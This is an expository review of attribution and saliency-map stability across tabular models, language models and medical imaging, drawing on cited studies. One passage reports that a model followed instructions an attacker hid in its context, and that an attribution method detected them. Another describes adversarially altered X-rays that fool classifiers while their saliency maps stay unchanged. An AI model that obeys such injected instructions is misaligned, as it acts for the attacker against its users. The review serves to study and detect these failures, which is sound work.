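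SHAP scores can reveal changes in the data that don't show up in the predictions. In one example, a model returns $x_1+x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same. With the training data as the background, however, the scores of $x_1$ move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and those of $x_2$ move down by the same amount. The background has to stay fixed, because replacing it with the new data would return both sets of scores to their original range and hide the change.

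A model's predictions cannot change while their SHAP scores all stay the same, because the scores add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains.

Mougan and colleagues used US census data from California in 2014 to train a model to predict who commuted for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to people across the country in 2018. California's 2018 data was the hardest for the detector to distinguish from the original data and Puerto Rico's was the easiest, with citizenship status as the main difference. This shows that the model was being applied to a different population, but not that its predictions there were worse.

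The method cannot detect a change in the relation between the features and the outcome, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. If a recession makes borrowers with the same records default more often, a fixed model gives them the same predictions and the same SHAP scores as before.

Averaging the scores can also hide a shift in the inputs. *FMMO* (2026) reports cases in which a multivariate drift detector detected a change that aggregated SHAP scores for tree models did not show. In the credit-risk study *CredWise* (2026), the global SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996 and the same top five features, although the distribution of borrowers' credit utilisation had shifted substantially since the training period. A global ranking based on average absolute scores depends largely on how widely each feature varies. If utilisation rises by ten points for every borrower and throughout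 the background data, a linear model's SHAP scores do not change.

### A fault or useful evidence

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, treat it as a fault when explanations change after an update that barely changes the predictions, and they require reliable explanations to stay stable across such updates. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead uses changes in SHAP scores as evidence of why supply-chain forecasts have deteriorated and how to repair the model.

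The example of the two credit agencies helps reconcile these views. If an update replaces the model $2a$ with $2b$, the main reason for a refusal moves from one agency to the other, and both explanations are correct. A lender can still reasonably object to the switch, but the remedy is to change how it updates the model, for example by fine-tuning. Smoothing the explanations would only hide the switch.

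Explanations from an old model can also become less accurate, either gradually or all at once. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied this with isolation forests, which flag unusual transactions as possible fraud. In each of four later periods, between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted, but tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. Ozechi set the five features that an explanation ranked highest to typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. Doing this with the old model's explanations still changed the retrained models' scores considerably, but less than doing it with new explanations.

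The gap did not widen in later periods. Retraining alone could produce a constant gap, since each new forest made new random splits and was trained on much less data than the original. Ozechi recommends tying every explanation to the model version that produced it, which is sensible whether the gap came from drift or from retraining.

A SHAP ranking that stays stable across model updates may mean that the importance scores are accurate, but it may also mean that the model failed to learn from the new data. In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), engineers repeatedly updated an industrial model as its data and the relationships in them changed, yet the SHAP order of the main features stayed nearly the same. The paper takes this stability as a sign that the scores are accurate. To rule out a failure to learn, the engineers would need to check the model's predictions against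 recent outcomes.

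## Token attributions in language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as input, and many language models also generate text. An attribution scores the input tokens or larger units such as sentences. The kinds of instability described so far also affect these scores, and text adds several others.

### What the scores explain

Suppose a lender gives a model the prompt "Maria missed three payments. She earns 40,000. Should we approve her loan?" and the model answers "No. An income of 40,000 is too low." An analyst deletes each of the first two sentences in turn and measures the effect. The table gives invented scores for four quantities the analyst could measure. Each score is the value for the full prompt minus the value without that sentence.

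| Quantity | Full prompt | Without the payments | Without the income | Score of payments | Score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusal in any wording | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the first token is "No" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | −5 | −6 | −12 | 1 | 7 |
| Similarity of the new answer to the old one | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

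The missed payments matter most for the refusal, but the income matters most for the answer as a whole. Both results are correct. The log-probability of an answer $r$ to a prompt $C$ is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(r\mid C)=\sum_t \log p(r_t\mid C, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

The answer repeats "40,000", which the model would be very unlikely to produce without the second sentence, and this one number outweighs the "No". An auditor who wants to know why the model refused needs the first row.

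A text classifier scores each class, so the first row is the natural choice for it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) starts from the probability of one predicted token and extends SHAP to longer outputs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of a whole answer or of one selected statement. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the similarity between answers.

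### Splitting, removing and combining tokens

Different models split words differently. BERT splits "deftly" into "def" and "tly", so an explainer can treat the word as one feature or two. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains all of "deftly wrought". SHAP gives each word ½ when the features are whole words, but when they are tokens, each of the three pieces gets ⅓, so the total for "deftly" rises to ⅔ although the classifier is the same. *The Query Channel* (2026) adds that very fine tokenization may make it impossible to recover faithful scores by masking tokens and querying the model.

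An explainer also needs a rule for removing a token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and mention replacing it with a placeholder as an alternative. Other researchers substitute a marker for unknown words or block the model's attention to the token. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" reverses the claim, while a placeholder leaves a gap that the model could fill with "not" or "very". Deletion and placeholder replacement therefore define different quantities to estimate, as do two choices of background data in SHAP.

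Removing many tokens at once usually leaves fragments that nobody would write, just as filling in features independently creates unrealistic loan applicants. The attribution scores are computed from the model's outputs on these fragments, so two models that give the same output on every real review can still get different scores.

A single score per token also cannot express how words combine. Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 0 for an empty text, −0.2 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 0.5 for "not bad". SHAP gives "not" a score of 0.65 and "bad" a score of −0.15. Removing one word at a time gives 1.5 and 0.7, so the score for "bad" changes sign. Neither pair of scores shows that "bad" raises the output only after "not".

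### Early comparisons across random seeds

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019) examines whether text classifiers trained with different seeds have similar explanations. Madhyastha and Jain trained convolutional and recurrent networks on film reviews, news, tweets, clinical notes and sentence pairs. They compared gradients, LIME and attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation contributes to the network's summary of the text.

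They report that on average 40 to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. If this is the Jaccard distance they use elsewhere, two lists still shared 57 to 75% of their entries. Each list contained the top 20% of tokens, so two random lists would share 20% of their entries on average.

The evidence is strongest for attention. The main results use ten seeds, and the runs with 100 seeds cover only attention in convolutional networks on three datasets. The LIME results cover two datasets and probably include sampling error, since Madhyastha and Jain do not describe rerunning LIME on the same network to measure it.

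One remedy averages a network's weights over all training steps and restarts each epoch from the average. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average and made all three kinds of explanation more consistent. Accuracy mostly held up, but the convolutional network's accuracy on diabetes notes fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. The two classifiers in each pair started with the same pretrained encoder weights but different random values in the classification layers. Depending on the encoder and dataset, they predicted the same class for 88 to 98% of test texts.

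Both versions of BERT classified one film review as positive, but their six highest-scored tokens under plain gradients had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The other tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" for one version and "heart", "suspense" and both pieces of "deftly" for the other.

The table shows the Jaccard similarity between the two models' top 25% of tokens, averaged over four encoders and four datasets, for texts on which the models agreed. The last column compares a trained classifier with a copy whose classification layers had random weights. Two random selections of 25% of the tokens would have a similarity of about 0.14.

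| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

For plain gradients, replacing the trained layers with random ones changed the explanation no more than retraining did. The randomized copy kept the same encoder, so much of the agreement in the first column probably comes from the encoder rather than from what the classifiers learned about sentiment. KernelSHAP distinguished trained from untrained layers much better.

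Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so with the same baseline and number of steps it gives identical functions identical scores. A similarity of 0.56 between the two trained classifiers' scores therefore shows that the classifiers are different functions that usually choose the same class, which is a case of model multiplicity. Zafar and colleagues instead call the classifiers almost functionally equivalent and treat their differing explanations as a failure of the explainers. They suggest redundancy as one cause, since each classifier can rely on different words when a film review contains several words of praise.

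Caraker and colleagues later looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens, whose meanings often overlap. They fine-tuned a language model on film reviews with five seeds and compared how attention-based scores ordered the tokens in each pair. The flip rate exceeded 10% in 14.5% of pairs, but with five models, a single one that orders a pair differently is enough to exceed that threshold. Adding random noise to every weight made 88% of pairs unstable, though ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights much less. Caraker and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

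### Rewording the input

If a paraphrase preserves the meaning and the prediction, the explanation should stay roughly the same. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced each word with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary with 20% probability. They explained three sentiment classifiers with KernelSHAP. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of texts with the same label. The table shows the results for test sentences from film reviews.

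| Model | Parameters | Original texts | Reworded texts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 14% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 10% |
| DistilBERT-base | 66 million | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | 23% |

The score compares the explanations of different reviews, never those of a review and its reworded version, so it does not measure how much an explanation changes under paraphrase. Two positive reviews can have different explanations because one praises the acting in its second word and the other the plot in its tenth. The fall in the score after rewording shows that the explanations of different reviews became slightly less alike. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to rewording, but its score fell the most in relative terms.

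Sampling error adds to the problem. Sakib and colleagues limited KernelSHAP to 100 evaluations per text. The film reviews in their second dataset are longer, averaging 227 words according to Zafar and colleagues, so a typical review had more scores to estimate than evaluations.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compares each prompt with an altered version of itself. When one trivial token was added to the end of a prompt, the Jaccard similarity of the most important tokens averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Each average covers only ten prompts. Because sampled answers can also alter the scores, attributing these differences to the extra token would require knowing the similarity between two runs on an unchanged prompt.

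### When the answer itself is random

Generative models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Naudot and colleagues show how this breaks a basic property of Shapley values. Let $h(S)$ be the similarity between the original answer and a new answer based only on the features in $S$. For a patient with a fever $F$ and a rash $R$, the scores are

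$$\phi_F=\tfrac12\bigl[h(F)-h(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[h(F,R)-h(R)\bigr]$$

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl[h(R)-h(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[h(F,R)-h(F)\bigr]$$

The two scores should add up to $h(F,R)-h(\emptyset)$, which requires the two $h(F)$ terms, one added and one subtracted, to cancel. If the software queries the model separately for each and gets a similarity of 0.9 for the added term and 0.5 for the subtracted one, the total is 0.2 too high.

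Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the correct total and reduces the queries for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024. However, it does not change the noise in the individual scores, because each symptom's score uses every subset exactly once with or without storage. Another run with an empty store would give different scores that also add up to the correct total. Naudot and colleagues warn that storage can make the model look less random than it is in use.

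Averaging 25 answers per subset reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth, but requires 25,600 queries for ten symptoms. The original answer is also random, and a different one would change what every score measures. Naudot and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1-mini, at a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness), but their argument about the total applies to any model with random answers.

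Scoring the log-probability of a fixed answer avoids this noise because the model does not generate a new answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the context into sentences, delete random subsets of them, compute the probability $p$ of the original answer each time, and use Lasso to fit a linear model to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For improbable answers, this is nearly equal to $\log p$. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences because only two sentences mattered much.

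On Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, the method's scores predicted the effect of further deletions better than attention weights, gradients or text similarity did. This is evidence of faithfulness, but it does not show how much the scores change between runs. The method uses the same selection step as LIME, so two sentences with nearly equal effects can swap ranks. Rankings are more reliable when one source has a much larger effect than the others. When the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in the context, the method ranked those instructions first in more than 95% of cases.

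The evidence on generative models is thin and mostly concerns older or smaller ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models, including the old GPT-2, but on only seven prompts. None of the experiments described here covers the leading models of 2026 or models that reason at length before answering. Naudot and colleagues point out that querying these reasoning models repeatedly is especially expensive.

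### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from one output and distributes its value backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. It uses a different rule for each type of layer and doesn't require removing tokens or generating new answers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers, the networks behind modern language models, require extra rules for products and normalisation, and early versions of the method left out part of the network. Two analysts who both report using relevance propagation may therefore have used different methods.

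*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that LRP scores can depend on how the factors in a multiplication are grouped. The rule for a product divides the value equally between its two factors. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, different groupings give different scores, although the output is always 24.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
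|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation through $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Propagation through $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting one input to zero, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A further test used two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders. The two networks' propagation scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients matched perfectly. In an ordinary transformer, a nonlinear step separates the two products, so software cannot regroup them this way. The experiment reveals a flaw in the propagation rule but does not measure how much it matters in practice.

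In BERT-base, the choice of rule had a large effect on short film reviews, where treating the attention weights as constants raised the correlation between the attributions and the effect of removing one token at a time from 0.22 to 0.52. On long reviews, it made almost no difference (0.25 and 0.26). Removal is an imperfect standard, because if either of two words is enough for a positive prediction, removing just one changes nothing. You et al. note that their results cover only BERT and simple attention networks.

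### Phrases and sentences instead of tokens

*More Than Words* (2021) extends SHAP and integrated gradients from tokens to phrases and sentences. Larger units should make explanations more stable for two reasons. First, there are fewer subsets to sample. A text of 100 tokens in five sentences has about $10^{30}$ subsets of tokens but only 32 subsets of sentences, so an explainer can evaluate every subset of sentences. Second, a sentence's score can stay the same when retraining shifts the model's reliance from one word of praise to another, but only if both words are in that sentence.

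Part of any improvement is only apparent, because the top-two overlap expected by chance is 0.40 with five sentences but 0.02 with 100 tokens.

The method of grouping tokens also affects the scores. In the "deftly wrought" example, treating the word as one feature gives it ½, while adding up its token scores gives ⅔. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds up only the positive token scores in each segment, which can favour long segments. If the tokens of an irrelevant 30-word sentence have random scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, a plain sum averages zero, but the sum of the positive scores averages 0.12.

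Scoring whole sentences also loses detail. *TokenShapley* (2025) argues for token-level scores because they show more precisely which part of a context a response depends on. If the lender's prompt had put Maria's income and her missed payments in one sentence, a sentence score could not show which of them led to the refusal. An analyst can score the sentences first and then use the remaining queries to score the tokens in the highest-ranked one. This narrows the search, but the token scores still depend on how the explainer splits and removes words.

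## Saliency maps in medical imaging

Researchers can compare a saliency map for a medical image with a radiologist's outline of the visible disease, a check that most text does not allow. The outline shows where the disease is, but the model may have used something else, so the value of this comparison depends on the purpose of the map.

A saliency map can show a clinician where a finding is. For this use, the map only has to match the finding's outline, however the software produced it. A map can also be used to reassure a clinician that a prediction is sound. In that case, it has to depend on what the model learned, and a reader study has to show that clinicians make better decisions with the map than without it.

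Developers also use maps to detect shortcuts, which are irrelevant features that happen to accompany a disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. To test whether maps reveal shortcuts, researchers need a model that is known to use one. They can create such a model, for example, by adding a mark to every diseased image in the training data.

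Early studies rarely tested their explanations. Durak and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning and were published between 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used two public sets of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images for pneumothorax and one with 14,863 for pneumonia. They fine-tuned InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 networks to detect each condition.

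They then made maps with eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. XRAI divides the image into regions and adds them to the map in order of their integrated-gradients scores.

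Every saliency method tested failed at least one of four criteria: its maps had to locate the disease, change when random weights replaced the learned ones, be similar across two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and be similar between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121.

For the first criterion, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel of a map as a prediction that the pixel shows disease. The score combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's outline or box) and recall (the share of that outlined or boxed area that the map highlights) over all thresholds. A perfect map scores 1.

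| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average map for all patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map combines the experts' markings from the training and validation images and does not use the new patient's X-ray, but only XRAI did significantly better than this fixed map on either dataset. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better when the network had random weights than after training.

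The networks in the last row had an advantage because they learned from the experts' markings, while the classifiers learned only whether each image showed the disease. The result still supports Arun and colleagues' recommendation to train a network to locate the disease when marked images are available.

Using a network that locates disease instead of a classifier need not reduce diagnostic accuracy. For pneumothorax, the locating network was a U-Net, a common design for outlining structures in images. Its AUC was 0.893, compared with 0.889 and 0.909 for the two classifiers. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

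### Similarity between separately trained networks

For pneumothorax, the SSIM between maps from two InceptionV3 networks ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two U-Nets reached 0.976, but explanations shouldn't be held to that standard, because both U-Nets learned to reproduce the same outlines and their outputs should be blank over most of an image, which raises SSIM.

Arun and colleagues also required an SSIM of at least 0.5, an arbitrary threshold they chose because it is halfway between 0 and 1. The similarity between maps of different patients, which they measured for the random-weights test, is a more informative reference.

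| Maps compared | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumonia | XRAI, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patient, two trained networks | 0.176 | 0.643 | 0.270 | 0.836 |
| Same patient, trained and random networks | 0.565 | 0.814 | 0.253 | 0.723 |
| Different patients, one trained network | 0.314 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.646 |

XRAI passed the 0.5 threshold for pneumothorax, but its maps of the same patient from two networks were only slightly more similar than its maps of two different patients. SmoothGrad's maps were less similar for the same patient than for different patients. The similarity between different patients was estimated from only 50 random pairs of maps, so small differences from it mean little.

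XRAI was the most repeatable method on both datasets, yet it failed the random-weights test on both. For pneumothorax, its maps from a trained network were more similar to maps from one with random weights than to maps from a second trained network. This is probably because XRAI's regions follow the patient's anatomy regardless of what the network has learned. A method can therefore be highly repeatable because of the image rather than the model.

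Some methods passed or failed the random-weights test by small margins. A method passed if its saliency maps from the trained and random networks were less similar than maps for different patients. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a threshold of 0.435, while plain gradients failed with 0.250 against 0.239.

The repeatability test used only two InceptionV3 networks per dataset, so one unusual training run could have changed the ranking of the methods. Elangovan and Ting later fine-tuned chest X-ray networks and found that the choice of explainer can also change which network looks most stable.

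Arun and colleagues concede that two networks need not have the same explanation, though they consider some agreement desirable. If one network detects pneumothorax from the lung and another from a chest drain, correct maps should differ. Agreement matters more when the maps are used to locate the disease, because its position doesn't depend on the network.

### When a map highlights the wrong place

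A benchmark that Elangovan and Ting cite compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. All seven were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', though it did better than they did on two of the ten findings. The gap was widest for small findings and complex shapes, which Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace.

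Such results do not reveal whether the map or the model is at fault. The table shows four possible cases for a pneumothorax detector.

| What the model relies on | Is the map faithful? | What the map highlights | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Yes | Collapsed lung | Good |
| Collapsed lung | No | Ribs and other sharp edges | Poor |
| Chest drain | Yes | Chest drain | Poor |
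| Chest drain | No | Collapsed lung | Good |

In the third case, the map reveals a dangerous shortcut but scores poorly because much of a drain can lie outside the area that the expert marked. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the fourth case, a convincing map would lead a clinician to trust a model that may fail on patients who have no drain yet. A good localization score does not rule this out, since the average map in Arun and colleagues' experiment located pneumonia fairly well without using a model.

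Researchers can distinguish these cases by editing the image. If removing the drain lowers the predicted probability of pneumothorax, the model relies on the drain, and a map that highlights it is correct. Deletion tests automate this by removing the highest-scored regions first and recording how the prediction changes. However, the altered images may not resemble real X-rays.

The same ambiguity arises outside chest imaging. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the optic nerve head and applied nine saliency methods. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, a depression in the optic disc, but the maps often gave the most weight to the background or to the nasal and temporal sectors of the image, which did not match standard medical criteria.

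Sigut and colleagues conclude that the maps may be of limited use as explanations. This conclusion is reasonable for a doctor who wants to compare a diagnosis with known signs of glaucoma, but the networks may really have used the background, and a developer would want to know that.

### Maps under deliberate changes to the image

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested whether maps change when predictions do. Their measure, prediction-saliency correlation (PSC), compares each image $i$ with an altered copy:

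$$\mathrm{PSC}=\mathrm{corr}_i\bigl(\mathrm{JS}(p_i,p'_i),\,\mathrm{JS}(m_i,m'_i)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $m$ is the map, primes mark their values for the altered copy, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A PSC of 1 means that larger changes in the prediction always go with proportionally larger changes in the map.

Zhang and colleagues studied 191,229 chest X-rays, 202 of which formed the test set, and 7,022 brain MR images. They trained two networks to recognise five findings in the X-rays and made saliency maps with seven methods. They then used an optimisation algorithm to alter the test images in two ways.

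In the first test, the algorithm reversed the predictions while keeping the maps as similar as possible. The average AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, but the structural similarity (SSIM) between the old and new maps stayed between 0.76 and 0.88. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) fell from 67.1% to 2%. In the second test, the algorithm moved the highlighted area towards a square in the top right corner while preserving the predictions. The AUC stayed at 0.88, but the SSIM with the original maps fell to between 0.32 and 0.54.

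The highest PSC was 0.26 in the first test and 0.13 in the second. Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the brain images. The X-ray tests, like Dombrowski and colleagues' tests on photographs, show the effect of deliberate changes rather than ordinary noise, although Zhang and colleagues sometimes describe the second kind of change as random.

The PSC values are also hard to interpret, so the SSIM values are clearer evidence. In the second test, the algorithm held every prediction nearly constant, which left almost no variation for changes in the maps to correlate with. Correlation also ignores the size of the changes. If three predictions change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and their maps by only 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the PSC is 1 even though the maps barely change.

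#### The commercial prototype and the two radiologists

Zhang and colleagues also tested a vendor's research prototype without access to its inner workings. They altered X-rays to fool three networks of their own and gave the same images to the prototype. Its average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its maps stayed above 0.88.

They conclude that the maps may be irrelevant to the prototype's output. But a drop of 8.6% could occur even if most predictions changed little, in which case most maps should have stayed the same. They do show four cases in which the predicted probability changed a lot and the map only slightly. A stronger test would measure map similarity across all images whose predictions changed substantially.

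Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and tried to pick the altered one in each pair. The less experienced radiologist was right in 63 pairs and the more experienced one in 121. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are hard to see.

Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the readers had to choose one image in every pair, one reader's score of 63 is almost nine standard deviations below what guessing would give, so that reader could apparently tell the images apart but usually chose the wrong one. If the readers could decline to choose, the low score is less surprising. The experiment tested whether readers could see the changes, not how radiologists respond to the maps.

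### How clinicians respond

Wrong explanations can do harm. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites an experiment in which readers performed worse when software showed them deliberately incorrect marks, and studies in which biased explanations made diagnoses less accurate. An unstable map that moves to the wrong region could plausibly have the same effect, but the experiment used fixed marks, so it did not test how clinicians respond when a map changes.

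Preference surveys do not resolve this question either. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from pituitary surgery with five kinds of information about the AI's output. The saliency map had the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62, compared with 4.18 for a map of the model's certainty. It scored significantly lower than the two certainty displays, but not significantly lower than the other two techniques.

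The researchers had drawn the maps by hand as illustrations, so the survey measured what surgeons thought of the idea of a saliency map. The surgeons might have rated real maps lower after seeing the highlighted areas shift between similar frames, or higher after using the maps to catch an error.

Clinicians can also like maps that depend little on the model. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly. In their own experiment, they randomised an InceptionV3 network layer by layer, starting from the output. Until the last step, guided backpropagation's maps remained more similar to the originals than different patients' maps were to each other.

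When two maps disagree, Durak and colleagues advise radiologists not to choose the one that matches their clinical intuition. They recommend checking validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor and making an independent judgment. They also warn that when newer vision-language models write a rationale for a diagnosis, the text may be plausible without describing how the model reached its prediction. Agreement between the rationale and a heat map is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

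### The FDA's work on testing explanations

The US FDA regulates software that analyses medical images, regardless of what explanations the software provides. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles under which developers should communicate a device's performance and limitations. Durak and colleagues note that these principles are not binding and that regulators still have no common standard for explanation quality.

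Lago, Zamzmi and Eich (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria for such a standard:

1. Consistency means low input sensitivity.
2. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the ground truth, such as a radiologist's outline.
3. Fidelity is another name for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness is the explanation's effect on the user's performance.

The results go on a scorecard that also lists the explainer and its software version, the intended users, the task and the known failures. This is a research proposal, not a requirement for approval.

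The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability*, applies the first three criteria to a network that detects breast lesions. The test set was 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion whose exact position the researchers knew. They compared Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main patterns from a network's feature maps, with Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the network and measures the effect on the output.

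The heat maps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Individual predictions may still have changed, so some of the changes in the maps may have been appropriate. One example involves a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a slight movement by the patient would cause. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen-CAM.

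The FDA researchers treat consistency as the first step in evaluating an explanation and plausibility as the next. A device should not pass on these two criteria alone, because Arun and colleagues' average map would do well on both even though it contains no information about the model. The map never changes, and for pneumonia it was more plausible than seven of the eight saliency methods.

The mammogram experiment did not test whether the maps help radiologists, which would require radiologists to read the same cases with and without them. To also measure the effect of instability, a study could show some of the radiologists maps from slightly different radiation doses, with the model's prediction held constant.

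## Averaging attributions over inputs, models and methods

An obvious remedy for an unstable attribution is to compute several and average them. Taking more random draws of LIME or SHAP reduces explainer noise. The averages described below, over inputs, models and methods, reduce other kinds of variation.

| Average over | What stays fixed | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of the input | Model, method | Input sensitivity |
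| Retrained models | Input, method | Differences caused by model multiplicity |
| Methods | Input, model | Disagreement between explainers |

Averages over inputs, models and methods cannot replace one another. In the two-credit-agency example, the model $2a$ has the gradient (2, 0) at every input, so averaging over noisy copies still gives (2, 0), as does averaging its gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP scores for the applicant with $a=b=1$. Only comparing it with other models reveals that $2b$ fits the records equally well. Conversely, if 25 retrained networks all compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$, their average gradient still switches from one feature to the other where $x_1=x_2$.

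The separation is less strict when the models are very similar. SmoothGrad averages over inputs, but it also kept most of its top features when Meyer and colleagues made small updates to their models. Its maps still differed widely between separately trained chest X-ray networks.

### Noisy copies of one input

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image a short distance towards a copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient map $M$ over a neighbourhood:

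1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the input $x$, adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
3. Compute a gradient map for each copy.
4. Average the maps.

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ illustrates how the noise level affects SmoothGrad. Its gradient gives a score of 1 to the smaller feature and 0 to the other. With unlimited noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad's score for $x_1$ is therefore the probability that $x_1$ is smaller after the noise is added, and its score for $x_2$ is 1 minus that probability.

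| Noise level $\sigma$ | Score of $x_1$ at (1, 1.01) | Score of $x_1$ at (1.01, 1) | Score of $x_1$ at (1, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

With $\sigma=0.1$, the first two points get almost the same explanation, and the third still gets a clear one. With $\sigma=1$, the attribution is stable mainly because it is less informative. Its scores hardly vary anywhere, and $x_2$ receives 0.42 at (1, 1.3), where a small change in $x_2$ has no effect.

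Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by eye. A standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values generally gave clear maps, but the best level depended on the image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

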